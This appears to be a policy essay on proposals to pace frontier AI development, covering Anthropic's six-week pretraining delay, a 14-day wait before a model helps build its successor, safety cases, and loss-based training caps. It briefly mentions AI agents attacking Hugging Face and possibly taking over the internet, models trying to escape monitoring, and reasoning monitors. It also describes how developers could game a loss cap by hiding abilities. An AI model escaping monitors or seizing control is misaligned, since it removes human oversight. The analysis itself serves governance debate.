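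In September OpenAI also proposed that developers make a safety case before they start a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Developers would have to produce this evidence before training could begin, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy let training continue unless a test gave a warning.

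To justify starting a pretraining run, a developer might argue that thieves could not copy the parameters, that its test environments would contain the model, that its monitoring would catch a model trying to get out, and that the model's abilities would stay within the range these protections were designed for. It could test the first three claims before the run by hiring people to attack its systems. The last claim is much harder to support, because scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities. A cautious developer would need to design its protections for a much more capable model than it expects, or pause the run at set points to test the model.

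OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to have a later deadline in mind. In his November essay, he wants labs to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time the models "are first used". That could be months after a pretraining run starts, too late to prevent theft of a partly trained model.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had opposed earlier calls for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about systems that deceive or attack. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but was more capable, could take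 over the entire internet.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay.

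Anthropic disclosed in the risk section of its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of the parameters and other intellectual property. According to Mowshowitz, it also told investors that Amodei's public call for pacing did not describe the company's own plans for developing or releasing models. The delay is compatible with that statement, but the prospectus and Amodei's call give rather different impressions of how willing the company is to slow down.

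Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of how Anthropic is using the delay. Over the preceding months, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it was moving more than 100 others. The most sensitive models must now be trained and run on computing clusters that few employees can access. Anthropic is also reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

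Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Customers can still use the models already on sale, including two released on 9 November. But Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and has delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

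If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will extend the delay. Amodei gives no test for whether the progress is sufficient, so the company will judge its own work.

### Can anyone check the delay?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece in the Tech Trenches newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

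The loss curve that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published four days later partly supports this suspicion, because it shows the company already had a much stronger unreleased model. Anthropic therefore had plenty of post-training to do, and the delay may have set it back less than it would a lab with no new model. The delay could still be genuine, since a lab with a strong unreleased model also has more reason to improve its security before it builds an even stronger one.

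Outsiders could check such claims in future. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He presented them as the way to verify promises about pacing. An evaluator could compare the planned and actual start dates and check what the chips were used for in between. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

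### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Amodei also announced a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He thinks current models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model during that time if Anthropic judges it safe to run internally.

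The purpose is to give people time to study a new model before it influences its successor. METR, a non-profit that had evaluators at Anthropic from August to October, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report.

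Two weeks is a short wait. If a lab finished a model of this kind every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of each cycle, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei calls the rule an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and he wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, or half to three quarters of the same cycle. The exemption for safety work is also open to dispute, because a model that finds errors in training software makes the next model safer and probably more capable, and for now Anthropic decides which purpose counts.

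The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, and accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the authorities could block training or release. They could also stop a company from training a model with certain abilities until its safeguards matched them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an earlier version of this last idea as a series of checkpoints. The idea is close to Anthropic's 2023 policy, but a regulator would enforce it on every frontier company. Anthropic dropped its own promise in February because competitors were not bound by it, so it is consistent for Amodei to ask for a law that binds them all.

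### A common limit on loss

Such a law must specify which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute to do this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* pointed out that governments were relying on larger pretraining runs to produce stronger AI just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. A compute threshold also doesn't account for better algorithms and data. Beam was trained with only a third of the EU's threshold, and a later model trained with the same compute could be much more capable.

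On 22 November Pachocki proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on training. Developers would agree not to train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. After meeting a milestone, developers would set the next limit and milestone.

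He worries most about research on pretraining itself. He thinks OpenAI's models could produce a burst of ideas for better pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they recently produced a burst of mathematical results. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. A limit on loss would apply whether people or machines had found the improvements, because loss measures the result.

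Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. But PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. OpenAI employees also said they were not making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, examined a simple version of the idea, in which labs would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

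A company can get around a minimum limit on loss by making a model's loss look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less obvious change could also work. Suppose the minimum is 0.70 and a new model has a loss of 0.68. If its developer trains it to give one correct token in every 500 a probability of one in a million, its measured loss rises to about 0.71 and it appears to comply.

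Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent technical auditors who can read a company's training code and data. The auditors might also train the model briefly to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could change the model's loss on next-token prediction. They still consider a limit on loss harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because the limit is a definite number. They think most of the blatant tricks would be discovered.

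The limit would also not restrict post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models could already become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Such a system could then help build smarter ones without lowering pretraining loss. Kaplan made much the same objection.

Their other main concern is that a cap could create an overhang of unused ideas, because a company barred from training a better base model can still work out how to make one. If research, data and chips kept improving fast enough to lower loss by 0.156 a year, the rate METR measured for 2026, the first model trained after a one-year cap could lower it by that much in a single step. A competitor could also steal the ideas during the cap.

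Larsen and colleagues want the agreement to also limit research on pretraining algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing power, followed by required delays before companies deploy a new model. These measures have their own overhangs, because a company can move chips back to research and still has any model it has waited to deploy. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which would be just as much of a problem for Pachocki's milestones.

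Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. An overhang makes matters worse only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained first, and labs could lift a limit gradually to make the jump less abrupt. A first agreement could also be extended to post-training. Their position seems right to me only with the condition they attach, because without outside auditors a limit on loss would be another promise that each company interprets for itself.

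### The cost of waiting

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, the delay uses up nearly half of that lead. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is 12 to 23% of that. Anthropic could delay a run this long once, and perhaps a few times, before a competitor passed it.

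Google showed no sign of slowing down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly hostile report on Amodei's essay, the company had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google claimed it ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September a Google employee had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

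In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states, China in particular, must not be the first to build powerful AI. He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks agreements with China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead allows for more caution than Amodei believes it does. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every country, since the objection about China would not apply to it.

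The United States gains little by training a new model sooner if a Chinese developer can steal it. A delay that makes theft much harder could protect more of the American lead than it gives up. This may be why Anthropic lists protecting the parameters first among its reasons.

Anthropic had warned investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Despite the delay, its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, they had fallen below the $83 at which the company had sold them in November.

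The rise is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. Tech Trenches points out that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. Amodei's essay also contained good news for the business, that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. At most, the price suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to hurt the company much. A delay of a year, or one that let Google take the lead, would be a better test. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

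### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Some critics think calls for restraint mainly serve the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules for frontier labs favor firms with large legal teams, and that the leading firms would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

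Tech Trenches makes the cost argument more precisely. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and can easily pay for government tests, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A new company trying to reach the frontier would face the same requirements with a fraction of the money. The newsletter also lists warnings since GPT-2 that were issued around the time of a product launch or fundraising round, including Amodei's September essay, which came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The author admits he cannot prove that anyone timed the warnings deliberately. AI companies launch products and raise money so often that many warnings would fall near one or the other by chance.

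The objection about costs is stronger for some rules than for others. The cost of audits and reports is largely fixed, so it burdens small companies more, but a company whose models are well behind the frontier would be exempt from the requirements. If the waiting period applied only to models that greatly advance what AI can do, it would probably slow the leaders most, because companies that are catching up could use older models and published methods while the leaders waited.

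A leaked draft bill gives critics better grounds for suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, Politico obtained the bill in October, and Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law.

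Six weeks later Amodei publicly took a different position. He wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with federal law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety document to satisfy a California law while keeping its own separate policy. Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, so it is too early to tell whether the bill Anthropic eventually supports in Congress will follow the essay or the draft.
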